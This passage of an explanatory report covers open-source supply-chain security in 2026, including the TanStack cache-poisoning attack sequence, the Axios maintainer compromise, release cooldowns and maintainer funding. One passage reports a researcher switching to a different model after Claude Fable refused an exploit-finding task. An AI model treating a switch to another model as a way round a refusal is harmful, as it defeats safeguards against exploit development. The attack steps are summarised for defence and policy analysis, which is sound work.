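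## Should releases be made faster or slower?

After Joakim releases the fix for the hang, downstream users' websites stay open to attack until they install it. But if an attacker publishes a malicious version of looseday, each hour that users wait before installing it gives somebody a chance to notice. The same automation can deliver either release. A workflow can publish it at midnight while the maintainers sleep, and a company's build system can install it a few minutes later.

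Maintainers control how long a fix takes to get from report to release, and users control how long they wait before installing it. So maintainers could release faster while users install more slowly.

### What trusted publishing leaves in place

Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived token to steal, but the registry accepts releases from any code that runs in the authorized workflow. Anyone who gets code into that workflow, or takes over an account that can change it, can publish a release.

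*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes packages that an outsider could have hijacked by reclaiming the name of a trusted repository. Since October, a new trusted-publishing setting expires if it is not validated within 48 hours.

Taking over a person works as well as taking over a name. In March 2026 an attacker posing as a company invited the maintainer of the JavaScript package Axios to a fake Slack workspace and tricked him into installing malware. The attacker then published a malicious version through his logged-in browser sessions. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argues that trusted publishing can confirm who published a package, but not whether that person meant to. (The newsletter's author was a target of the same campaign, and admits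 that he might have clicked on a quieter day.)

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack makes popular building blocks for web applications, and it had adopted trusted publishing. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes without stealing an npm token. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The attacker opened a pull request. A workflow that measured the size of the finished code ran the attacker's code automatically.
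2. That code put poisoned files into a cache that the release workflow also used. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. It loaded the poisoned files.
4. The malicious code took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and published straight to npm.

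The malicious code had broken the tests, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran. TanStack considers this lucky, since a more careful attacker could have stayed hidden for hours longer.

Whoever wrote the pull-request workflow had seen the danger and given the untrusted part read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't cover the cache. Cline's maintainers had made much the same mistake.

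TanStack had no internal alert for the attack, which an outside researcher reported 20 to 30 minutes after it began. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to remove the files for nearly all of the 42 packages, which delayed the removal by hours.

The attacker attributed the malicious change to a fake "claude" identity. They used methods from published research and copied one script directly from the attack on tj-actions. Either an agent or a patient person who read security blogs could have put these pieces together.

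### What valid provenance proves

According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the malicious versions carried valid provenance. It correctly showed that the packages came from TanStack's release workflow, but not that the maintainers had chosen to publish them or that the packages matched the public code. Nesbitt (2026), a developer who studies package registries, points out that signing comes last, so an attacker can interfere with any earlier step and still get a valid signature.

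Missing provenance is often more informative, as it was with the unauthorised Cline release. GitHub (2026) sells large companies a "package firewall" that can check for a downgrade in provenance. A determined attacker will try to publish through the real workflow, as in the ChainDrop attack, but that is harder than using a stolen password.

TanStack complains that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. Once a maintainer has set it up, any code running in the workflow can obtain permission to publish. TanStack suggests either requiring a person to approve releases or detecting those that come from an unexpected step of the workflow.

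### How many projects have moved

Nesbitt scanned the workflows of Python packages between 9 and 11 May. About 56,000 repositories used the standard GitHub action (a ready-made workflow step) for publishing to PyPI. Only about 22 per cent of them had moved to trusted publishing, which leaves about 44,000 with a stored token. Some of these have a good reason not to have moved, because PyPI doesn't yet support trusted publishing from a workflow that several repositories share.

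He also went through six recent attacks that ended with malicious releases on PyPI. The table follows his reading of them.

| Attack | How the attacker published | Would trusted publishing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| lightning | With a long-lived token that leaked some other way | Yes |
| Ultralytics, LiteLLM, telnyx | With tokens stolen from badly configured workflows | Partly |
| elementary-data, mistralai and guardrails-ai | By getting a valid identity from the real workflow | No |

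So the 44,000 projects should still switch, but they also need safe workflows. Ninety-one per cent of repositories that use other people's actions refer to at least one by a movable tag, as the victims of the tj-actions attack did. A year after that attack, 336 packages still fetched the same tool this way.

These figures count risky settings, and Nesbitt calls them an upper bound on what attackers could exploit. He narrowed the count for one fault, which lets a stranger's text become part of a command. About 21,000 repositories showed the pattern. Attackers could control the text in 1,396 of them, and in 99 a stranger could also trigger the workflow while it had access to secrets. After further checks, ten remained in which the same job had a stored PyPI password and permission to change the repository. That is about one in 2,100, but a worm needs only one suitable repository to start spreading.

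### The argument over defaults

In an earlier essay, Nesbitt argues that GitHub should make its default settings safe even if this breaks people's workflows. Optional protections appeal to maintainers who already pay attention, and everyone else reasonably assumes that the defaults are fine. He would accept some broken builds in return for four changes:

- Workflows in all public repositories get read-only access unless a maintainer grants more.
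- GitHub refuses to paste strangers' text into commands.
- Workflows that handle strangers' pull requests can't load shared caches.
- Any workflow that can publish must name the exact version of every action it uses.

He says GitHub's staff reply that new defaults would break existing workflows. He agrees that they would, and accepts this as a good reason for caution in private repositories, where the owners bear most of the harm. In public repositories, the people whose builds would break are mostly not the people attackers are now compromising.

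GitHub took a middle course in February 2023, when it made workflow access read-only by default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). Three years later, the attack on elementary-data used write access that the project's workflow had by default.

Nesbitt's repeated scans of the most important Python packages also suggest that warnings don't work for long. Between 6 and 28 April, while several attacks were in the news, the number of movable references fell by 15 per cent. By 11 May it had risen slightly.

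GitHub has gone further since he wrote. In July, GitHub (2026) summarised its recent work on npm and on workflows, which includes most of these changes:

| Change | Date | Does it protect people who do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Optional human approval of npm releases | May 2026 | No |
| Workflows that strangers can trigger can't alter the main shared cache | June 2026 | Yes |
| GitHub's standard action for fetching code refuses strangers' code in risky workflows | June 2026 | Only if they use a movable tag |
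| npm stops running packages' install scripts by default | npm 12, due July 2026 | Once they upgrade npm |
| Dependabot waits three days before proposing an ordinary update | July 2026 | Yes, if they use Dependabot |
| npm tokens that skip the second login check can't publish directly | About January 2027 | Yes |

The cache change would have blocked the second step of the TanStack attack without anyone at TanStack having to do anything. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes it as closing a common route to more powerful workflows. The change also achieves much of what Nesbitt wanted from his rule on caches.

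The change to fetching code is the clearest case of GitHub choosing to break existing workflows. GitHub (2026) makes the unsafe pattern fail in version 7 of the action. It also planned to extend this to older versions for anyone using a broad movable tag such as "v4", but later postponed the extension. A workflow that names an exact version has to be updated by hand or by a tool like Dependabot. TanStack's vulnerable workflow named version 6.0.2, so the extension would not have applied to it. Naming an exact version protects a project against malicious updates, but it also keeps out safety improvements like this one.

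GitHub's March roadmap included a lockfile that would record the exact version of every action. GitHub's July summary mentions neither the lockfile nor read-only access for old repositories. In GitHub's discussion of the lockfile plan, *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking*, the maintainer of zizmor, which Nesbitt used for his scan, asks GitHub to make locking compulsory eventually "because the median user won't" opt in.

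### From public fix to working attack

One argument for faster releases is that open-source developers usually work in public, so attackers can read a fix before users can install it. Linux developers often publish a security fix without saying what it is for, while engineers on a private list know the reason. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes how this failed in May, when an outsider noticed one such fix, worked out what it was for and published an exploit five days before the embargo was due to end.

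Agents make this sort of detective work much easier. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his own agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before a public patch was available. Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task, according to Willison (2026). Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that open source will have to change how it handles security.

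Madhavapeddy's website also received requests attempting a similar attack about ten minutes after a patch appeared. Willison takes this as a sign that automated tools are monitoring public repositories. They may well be, but websites receive hostile requests like these all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence, although he already knew there was something to find.

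One view is that projects should patch and release faster. Jeremy Stanley, writing on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), is tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with AI, since others could find it just as easily. Valsorda's argument about confidentiality also supports faster releases. If they are right, a project gains little by keeping a fix secret for two months while it prepares the perfect release.

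### Fixes that never reach a release

Some fixes become public but never reach the version that people install. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for these backport gaps. He told Bressers that maintainers usually know the fix is for a security problem, and that the commit often contains the security advisory's number. An attacker can therefore search for that number and check whether the latest release contains the fix.

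Nisimi blames the manual work involved. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, and someone has to copy the fix into each one. Some projects have automated the copying with a label, but people forget to apply it. In other projects the automation doesn't work properly. Small teams also tend to put new features first.

Nisimi has scanned public code widely and says his results run "in the thousands". He gives no breakdown, so it isn't clear how many an attacker could use. But for each genuine gap, updating promptly doesn't protect users, because there is no safe version to update to.

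### How often do attackers arrive first?

The security company VulnCheck found that 28.96 per cent of the vulnerabilities known to have been first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published. The share of all flaws attacked that early is much smaller. Only about 1 per cent of the flaws published that year had confirmed attacks by the end of the year, so attackers probably used about three in 1,000 by publication day, or somewhat more, because VulnCheck's total also includes older flaws.

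The 28.96 per cent also includes attacks that began before there was a fix. Faster installation wouldn't have stopped those attacks, but a faster release might have.

The October 2026 emergency in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, is a good example. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The security company Wiz found the first flaw with the help of AI models from Google and OpenAI. The August and September dates below come from Wiz's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

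| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the reports and starts work on a fix |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit them |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix |
| 23 October | Still no confirmed break-in |
| 26 October | Confirmed exploitation of a researcher's decoy servers, but no reports of mass attacks |

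Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) describes the October attempts. News of the flaws had leaked before the fix was ready. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers a separate set of decoy servers, which received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release and recorded attempts from only nine addresses over two days. The decoys couldn't be broken into, so their records show that people tried the attack but not whether it would have worked.

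By 23 October the operators of a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) had joined the attacks, and VulnCheck had found a way around one of the defences that made the attack unreliable. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) nevertheless found no confirmed compromise of a real server. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation three days later.

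Those defences may explain the lack of mass attacks, or the reason may be the rush to install the fix, which *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes as worldwide. Quiet break-ins may also take weeks to discover. So an early exploit doesn't always cause early harm, but it would have been reckless on 21 October to count on avoiding it.

The PHP project released the fix 58 days after the report, and nearly half of that time passed before it acknowledged the report. Installing the fix three days sooner would have saved a user very little time by comparison. Most of the time that could have been saved was on the maintainers' side, where the shortage of people is worst.

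### How long should users wait?

A cooldown is a deliberate delay before users install a newly published version. Suppose a company's build system normally installs each new version of looseday as soon as it is published. In one case, an attacker publishes a malicious version, and PyPI removes it after six hours. In another, Ruth and Joakim release a security fix, and attackers have a working exploit 20 hours later.

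| Cooldown | Malicious version | Security fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company installs it | Protected before the exploit arrives |
| 12 hours | Never installed | Protected with 8 hours to spare |
| 3 days | Never installed | Exposed for 52 hours |

No single cooldown on installing new releases is long enough to catch every malicious release and short enough to deliver every security fix before attackers exploit the flaw. A 12-hour cooldown works only if defenders discover a malicious release within 12 hours and attackers take longer than that to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out. Defenders noticed ChainDrop within an hour, but they took five weeks to notice the XZ backdoor. Attackers were trying to exploit a PHP flaw before the fix came out, so any delay in installing it would have left users exposed for longer.

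The answer also depends on what is in the release. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × c × M > a × V

where q is the chance that the new version is malicious, c the chance that someone catches it during the cooldown, and M the loss from installing it. On the other side, a is the chance that an attacker exploits the old version while the company waits, and V is the loss if that happens.

Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, a three-day cooldown catches 95 per cent of those, and installing one would cost the company $100,000. Waiting then saves an average of $9.50 per release. If the release only adds Finnish month names, the delay costs almost nothing, so the company should wait. For security fixes it depends on the flaw:

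| What the flaw allows | Loss if attacked | Waiting pays if the chance of attack in those three days is below |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the website | $2,000 | 1 in 210 |
| Taking over the server | $100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |

If attackers quickly exploit three in every 1,000 new flaws, and reach one user in 20 within three days, a user's average chance of being attacked through a new flaw in that time is about 1 in 6,700. On these numbers, the company should install the server fix at once but can wait until other people have tried the fix for the hang. The chance was presumably much higher for PHP2Shell, because attacks had already begun.

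Dependabot can't measure how much a frozen website would harm its owner. By default, it applies the three-day cooldown to ordinary updates and proposes security updates immediately, which is sensible. But if the exemption for security fixes relied on release notes, an attacker could label a malicious version an urgent fix. Requiring a public advisory that somebody outside the project has checked is safer. A genuine fix without an advisory would then have to wait with the ordinary updates, so Ruth and Joakim should publish their advisory at the same time as the release.

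A cooldown on new versions also does nothing about old tags that an attacker moves to malicious code, as happened at Trivy.

### Somebody has to look first

A cooldown helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. If every user waited three days and nobody examined a malicious release, they would all install it on the fourth day.

Ordinary users often aren't the ones who find malicious packages. Kurmi (2026) reports in *TanStack npm Packages Compromised* that StepSecurity's automated feed flagged the malicious TanStack releases on the day they appeared. Scanners like this read packages as soon as they reach the registry, so scanning would still work if every company adopted a cooldown on new releases. Attackers would also reach fewer victims before their packages were flagged.

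People discover some attacks only by using the software, as happened with the XZ backdoor. If fewer people installed new versions early, it would take longer to discover such attacks. An attacker could also write malware that does nothing for a week, though a scanner that reads the code might still catch it.

For now, new releases have plenty of early users. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of release. A company that waits benefits from problems hitting those users first and from scanning it may not pay for. This is the same free-riding as in Varian's model, but here it does no harm as long as the scanners keep running.

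### Asking a person to approve

Maintainers can also add a delay before anyone can install a release. On npm, a workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and a maintainer releases it after passing a second login check (InfoQ, *npm Staged Publishing Available*, 2026). According to npm's documentation, trusted publishing normally lacks this proof that a person was present.

This largely addresses TanStack's complaint, provided that the maintainers allow their workflow only to add packages to the queue. The attacker's 84 versions would then have stayed in the queue until someone questioned where they came from. Projects that still use tokens can create tokens with the same limit. But according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), such a token can still change which existing version npm offers as the latest, so a thief might use it to direct people to an old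 version with a known flaw.

Approval works best against releases that nobody expected. If an attacker adds malicious code to a release that Ruth started herself, she will see the right version number and probably approve it. To catch the malicious code, she would have to compare the package with the public code. An agent could do the comparison and show her only the differences. That comparison would have exposed the many ChainDrop versions that had no matching change in the repository.

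The time spent on approvals depends on how often a project publishes. If looseday has 12 releases a year, Ruth would spend 12 minutes a year on approvals that take a minute each, or four hours if she compared the files by hand for 20 minutes each time. A project with nightly releases would need about six hours a year for one-minute approvals and 122 hours for 20-minute comparisons. It would probably do better to leave nightly versions unapproved and publish them as a separate package.

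*NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing* describes maintainers' annoyance at renewing tokens every 90 days or less and then reconfiguring everything that uses them. Approving releases by phone may also replace that work, and maintainers might prefer it.

For volunteers, the larger burden is having to be available. Adventures in Nodeland proposes that the most popular packages should need a second maintainer's approval, which would help if an attacker controlled one maintainer's computer. Suppose a project has two maintainers, each unavailable a fifth of the time, independently of each other. A release would have to wait 4 per cent of the time if either could approve it, but 36 per cent of the time if both had to. A project with a single maintainer couldn't follow the rule.

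A wait like that hardly matters for a change to Finnish month names, but it could leave users exposed for a week if one of the two is on holiday when a security fix is ready. They should make sure both are available to approve the release before Joakim makes the fix public. Attackers can start work as soon as the code is in the repository, even if nobody can install the new version yet.

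## Who funds and staffs the defence?

A project can require two people to approve each release only if it has at least two people. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) reports a Reddit user's count of who wrote every change to 23 core projects, including xz, sudo and bash. Eleven of the 23 relied on one or two people. A different choice of projects could give a very different share, and the count misses people who only review code or answer reports. But many of these programs still have small teams, even though much of the world's software depends on them.

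### How many maintainers are paid?

The often-quoted figure that 60 per cent of maintainers are unpaid comes from Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, which summarises a survey of more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024, before the surge in AI-written reports. According to tianpan.co's *60% of OSS Maintainers Are Unpaid, 44% Report Burnout*, nearly 60 per cent had also left a project or considered leaving one.

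Tidelift had a commercial interest in the subject of its survey, because it passes money from companies to maintainers. The results cover only the people who chose to answer. They also give every maintainer equal weight, whether a million programs use their package or none do, so they can't show how many important packages have unpaid maintainers.

Paid maintainers spent 13 per cent of their time on security and unpaid ones 10 per cent. The difference in hours is probably much larger. Someone paid to work on a package for 20 hours a week would spend 2.6 hours on security, while a volunteer with five hours a week would spend half an hour. Paying maintainers may therefore help security mostly by giving them more time overall.

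Paid work can also end, as it did when ESLint, the JavaScript checker, closed its paid contributor programme in November 2026. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) places the closure among several projects' responses to the strain of AI-generated code.

### Cash, credits and finished work

Companies have announced a good deal of support for open-source security in 2026, but they count very different things as support.

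| Support | What it consists of | Does it add maintainer-hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants through the Linux Foundation, March 2026 | $12.5 million in cash | Yes, where it pays people |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in model credits, $4 million in cash | Only the cash can |
| GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, per project | $10,000 in cash, $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service, three weeks of training | About 100 at $100 an hour, minus the training time |
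| Open Source Pledge, in which companies pay maintainers directly | $7.2 million in cash so far | Yes, if maintainers can cut back other work |
| Google's CodeMender agent, April to October 2025 | 72 security fixes | No, but it saves time on drafting |
| MDASH pilot | Researchers' time and 99 checked reports | No, but it saves time on checking |

The $12.5 million came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). OpenSSF and its sister programme Alpha-Omega manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million in total. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, and said that OpenSSF could also help maintainers process their reports.

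Glasswing offers 25 times as much in credits as in cash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shares the credits among large companies, which also scan their own products, and over 40 other organisations, so only part of the $100 million goes towards open source. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many volunteer-run projects. (Some of this may overlap with the $12.5 million, so adding up the announcements could count the same money twice.)

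Credits help a maintainer who would otherwise have paid for a model. But a model can produce more findings than the maintainer has time to read, so $100,000 of credits can leave a volunteer with more work.

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that companies also formed at least five coalitions between May and July. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, and the security company Chainguard launched Athena. The Linux Foundation started Akrites, its financial-sector forum started an alliance called OSERA, and the chip maker NVIDIA started the Open Secure AI Alliance. Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, far more than all the grants in the table, but Red Hat directs it towards packages that its business customers use.

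Governments contribute too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds the maintenance of open-source software that many others rely on. GitHub has commissioned a study of how governments could fund more of this work. In the United States, the White House launched Gold Eagle in July to receive reports of flaws and coordinate fixes. Poireault quotes its promise to use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which doesn't suggest much new money for maintainers.

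### What $12.5 million would buy

If the entire $12.5 million grant paid for maintainers' time at $100 an hour, it would buy 125,000 hours, or about 70 full-time people for a year.

The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, told Poireault's magazine in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. The table combines that figure with Aniszczyk and colleagues' range of one to eight hours per report. The last row uses looseday's invented figures.

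| Work at each project | Hours a year | Projects the grant could cover for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 messages a month, 1 hour each | 840 | 148 |
| 70 messages a month, 4 hours each | 3,360 | 37 |
| 70 messages a month, 8 hours each | 6,720 | 18 |
| One report a week, 5.6 hours each including fixes | 291 | 429 |

Anthropic alone had disclosed flaws to 680 projects by November. Most of them presumably receive fewer reports than OpenSSL, but the grant still couldn't fund triage staff at every project for long.

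The $12.5 million grant looks more generous as a way to clear a fixed backlog. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed, it didn't know of patches for 4,458. If each needed nine maintainer-hours, like a checked report at looseday, fixing them all would take about 40,000 hours and cost $4 million at $100 an hour. That is about a third of the grant, and about as much as Anthropic gave in cash. The grant would run out only if the flaws took more than 28 hours each on average.

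Some fixes will take far longer than nine hours, and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch. Even so, a lack of money seems unlikely to explain the whole backlog. Joakim has a job, and offering to pay him for an extra weekend of work doesn't give him the time to do it. He may not want to do it either. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*, respondents in two surveys ranked learning, creative work and making an impact above getting paid. A foundation could hire a contractor, but the contractor would have to learn the code, and Joakim would still have to review the fixes.

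### Paying for reviewers

Drupal, a system for building websites, designed its grant from Alpha-Omega to avoid overloading its volunteer reviewers. Farriss, in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, explains that a full-time engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them. Drupal doesn't let engineers approve their own fixes, so the findings would have piled up. The grant instead pays for part of several people's time. One person writes fixes, two review them, and another looks after the servers and update system.

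The team resolved ten security issues in six weeks, more than the eight it had promised for six months. The target may have been too low. By October, five months in, Alpha-Omega credited the initiative with handling 256 AI-assisted advisories. The team had expected to spend most of its effort finding and fixing flaws, but it also had to adapt Drupal's process to many reports that were better than expected.

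The two paid reviewers already belonged to Drupal's volunteer security team, and Farriss says the grant partly pays for work they would otherwise have done for free. A thousand paid hours therefore add fewer than a thousand hours of review, though the money may still be well spent if it keeps the reviewers from quitting. The grant lasts only six months, and Farriss asks for lasting funding that the community controls.

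PHP's experience is less encouraging. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) called October's PHP2Shell emergency a perfect example of why companies should give such projects both money and people. Quintin describes PHP as depending on a few volunteers in their free time. But before the emergency, the PHP Foundation already had a grant-funded security effort equivalent to Drupal's, and Farriss's team had been exchanging tools with it. PHP still took four weeks to acknowledge the first report. Funding a security effort doesn't guarantee that somebody opens an urgent message promptly, though PHP might have taken longer without the grant.

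### Importance and visibility

Alpha-Omega tries to choose projects by importance, using expert opinion, a "criticality score" and a census by Harvard researchers of widely used packages. But it can reach only a few. SoftwareSeni's *Why the open source maintainer crisis became a boardroom emergency* puts its 2025 spending at $5.8 million across 14 projects, an average of about $414,000. The money paid for over 60 security audits and led to fixes for 52 vulnerabilities.

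Companies that want to pay maintainers directly often don't know whom they depend on. The Open Source Pledge asks them for $2,000 a year per developer they employ. Vlad Miricioiu, who worked on the pledge, says in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that companies kept asking him whom to pay. He began scanning their dependencies and found large gaps. A package can contain a compiled copy of another program without listing it, so the package's users can't see that they also depend on that program's maintainers.

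If a company asked its developers which packages deserve funding, they would probably name ESLint but not keyv, even though ChainDrop began with the account of keyv's only maintainer.

Programmes that take applications have a similar bias. Maintainers must apply to GitHub's fund and then complete three weeks of training, which is hardest for those who already can't keep up. *The zero-cost fallacy*, an essay from the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the current system patronage for "the lucky few" and charity for everyone else.

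Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while Apache took in $2.4 million. These figures are total revenue, not security spending, and the two organisations do different jobs. But the difference in revenue explains why $1.5 million from Anthropic matters more to Apache than it would to the Linux Foundation.

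Allocating money strictly by importance wouldn't be ideal. A famous project with ten paid security engineers may gain little from an eleventh, while a less important package with nobody reading its security reports could gain a lot from one day of work a week. A funder would have to estimate how much risk each extra hour removes, which is much harder than counting downloads.

### Does the money improve security?

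The broadest evaluation is *O$$ Security* (2024), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The paper reports finding no earlier large-scale study of the question. It compares who funded the 1,000 most downloaded projects in each of the Python and JavaScript ecosystems with the projects' scores on OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automatic check of security practices.

According to Tidelift's *New report from Atlantic Council*, projects with some kinds of general-purpose funding had moderately better scores, but the researchers considered the statistical evidence only moderately strong. The funding may not have caused the better scores, since well-run projects may also find it easier to attract money.

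The Scorecard is also an imperfect measure. *Does more money improve open source security* quotes the researchers' example of a funded project that pays for an audit and fixes the flaws it finds, which makes the code safer but may not change the score. A project with a good security policy may also lose points because the policy file has an unexpected name.

Tidelift's survey has much the same problem with cause and effect. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* compares the practices that maintainers reported:

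| Practice | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 76% | 68% |
| Automatic code analysis | 75% | 59% |
| Fixes and recommendations for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% |

Turning on two-factor login takes a volunteer a few minutes, and the gap between paid maintainers and volunteers is only eight points. The gaps are twice as large for practices that take continuing work, as one would expect if paid maintainers have more time. But companies may also prefer to pay people who already do this work.

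Funders' own results are harder still to interpret. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports 191 new CVEs and over 600 leaked secrets detected and resolved after the fund had supported 138 projects. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) counts more than 500 fixed code-scanning alerts across 67 projects. Resolving a leaked secret is useful, but new CVEs may mean that maintainers looked harder, the code was worse than they thought, or they became more willing to publish vulnerabilities. Neither account compares the projects with similar ones that received no support.

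A funder with more suitable applicants than it can support could cheaply test whether funding helps by choosing among them at random. A year later, it could compare how long funded and unfunded applicants took to answer reports and ship fixes.

### The registries' bills

Package registries also need money, because their staff remove malware and run trusted publishing. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) projects that they will serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026 and puts their combined costs at "millions of dollars per year". Most run on donated servers, grants, small paid teams and volunteers. npm, which GitHub owns, is an exception. Alpha-Omega has paid for some registries' security staff, development and audits.

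AI raises these costs as well. PyPI was adding nearly 900 packages a day in 2026, about two and a half times its 2025 rate. Each one takes up storage and might contain malware. Agents also download packages as they work.

In September 2025 several organisations that run registries argued in a joint statement, Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), that the companies using registries most heavily should help to sustain them. The organisations formed a working group under the Linux Foundation in May 2026 to work on funding, share security information and develop common rules. The OpenJS Foundation, a founding member, says that growth in automated use, security reports and abuse now threatens security as well as budgets. Compare the Cloud's *Open source registries hit machine-scale consumption* notes that there is no agreement on who should pay.

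Each download costs the registries very little. If running them costs $10 million a year in total (an assumed figure), a million downloads cost $1. A company that downloaded packages 50 million times a year would owe $50, which might not cover the cost of billing it. Charging per download would also put off hobbyists, whom the registries want to keep serving free. OpenSSF therefore wants businesses to become paying customers, and some registries have begun trying new approaches.

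### Should AI companies pay?

AI companies have already accepted some responsibility, but there is disagreement over how much they owe. AWS describes the $12.5 million as help with "a surge in AI-enhanced and AI-generated" vulnerability reports.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI companies owe open-source projects considerably more. In June, Anthropic had 23,019 findings from over a thousand projects. It had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 97. The essay says AI companies should support the projects that receive their reports, publish more data about their searches, and avoid treating open source as a place to test their models or win business customers. The companies would benefit too, since they also use open-source packages. The attack on the Axios package, for instance, affected a developer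 tool at OpenAI.

Defenders of AI bug-finding can argue that the flaws were already there and that finding them is a service. Jim Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which received part of Anthropic's donation. He makes a similar case in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), arguing that AI that both finds and patches flaws will greatly reduce the burden on maintainers, provided they get it free. He reports that Kroah-Hartman, initially sceptical, now finds some AI patches "pretty good". Anthropic adds in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that other companies will probably have equally capable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. If they did, attackers would soon find many of the same flaws.

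This is a good reason to look for flaws, but it doesn't settle who should pay for fixing them. Suppose a correct, well-checked report takes Ruth nine hours, worth $450 at $50 an hour, and saves looseday's users an expected $5,000. Everyone together is $4,550 better off, but Ruth is $450 worse off. If Anthropic had to pay her for each report, she would break even. But Anthropic receives little of the $5,000, so it might send fewer reports, and the users would lose far more than she gained.

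False reports benefit no one, so a charge that discourages them does only good. It therefore makes sense for those who submit reports to pay for checking them, since they can control that cost, and for the companies that use the software to pay for most of the fixing. AI companies would contribute to both.

Timing also weakens the reply. Without AI, the flaw in looseday might have stayed hidden until 2040. The models that find it for Ruth also help attackers find it, so she has to deal with it now. A volunteer who could have fixed twenty flaws over twenty years may not be able to fix them all this autumn. AI companies burden her by making old flaws urgent, even if they wrote none of the faulty code.

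It would be difficult to bill AI companies for the time maintainers spend on reports. Anthropic knows which reports it sends in its own campaigns, but a stranger who sends a maintainer ten bad reports may have used any company's model, or one downloaded for free. If AI companies instead paid into a common fund according to their revenue, nobody would need to trace each report, but the companies would have less reason to check what they send.

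Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. Getting other companies to pay for the software they use may be harder. Asked about this a month after PHP2Shell, PHP Foundation board member Nils Adermann worried that people would "just not care enough to actually do anything about it" (Slashdot, *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?*, 2026).

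## Who bears the loss when a package is compromised?

A company has less reason to pay to defend a package if others bear most of the loss when that defence fails. The March 2026 attack on Axios shows fairly clearly who bears the loss, because the lead maintainer, several security companies and OpenAI all published accounts of it. Programs use Axios to fetch data over the web, and it has over 100 million downloads a week.

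### From one computer to OpenAI

Google researchers Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the axios compromise to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. The group began targeting Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, about two weeks before the attack. In his post-mortem, parts of which Solar Designer (2026) reproduces in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, Saayman says the attackers posed as a company and used a Slack workspace with plausible channels and what he presumes were fake profiles, including some of other open-source maintainers. During a video call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and the "missing item" he installed gave the attackers control of the machine. They had also copied the likeness of the company's founder, possibly with AI, though he doesn't say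 how.

Accounts differ on how the attackers then published the compromised package. Adventures in Nodeland quotes Saayman on hijacked browser sessions, while Sharma (2026), in *Behind the Scenes*, says they stole a long-lived npm token. This matters for prevention because a registry can abolish long-lived tokens but can't stop maintainers from logging in.

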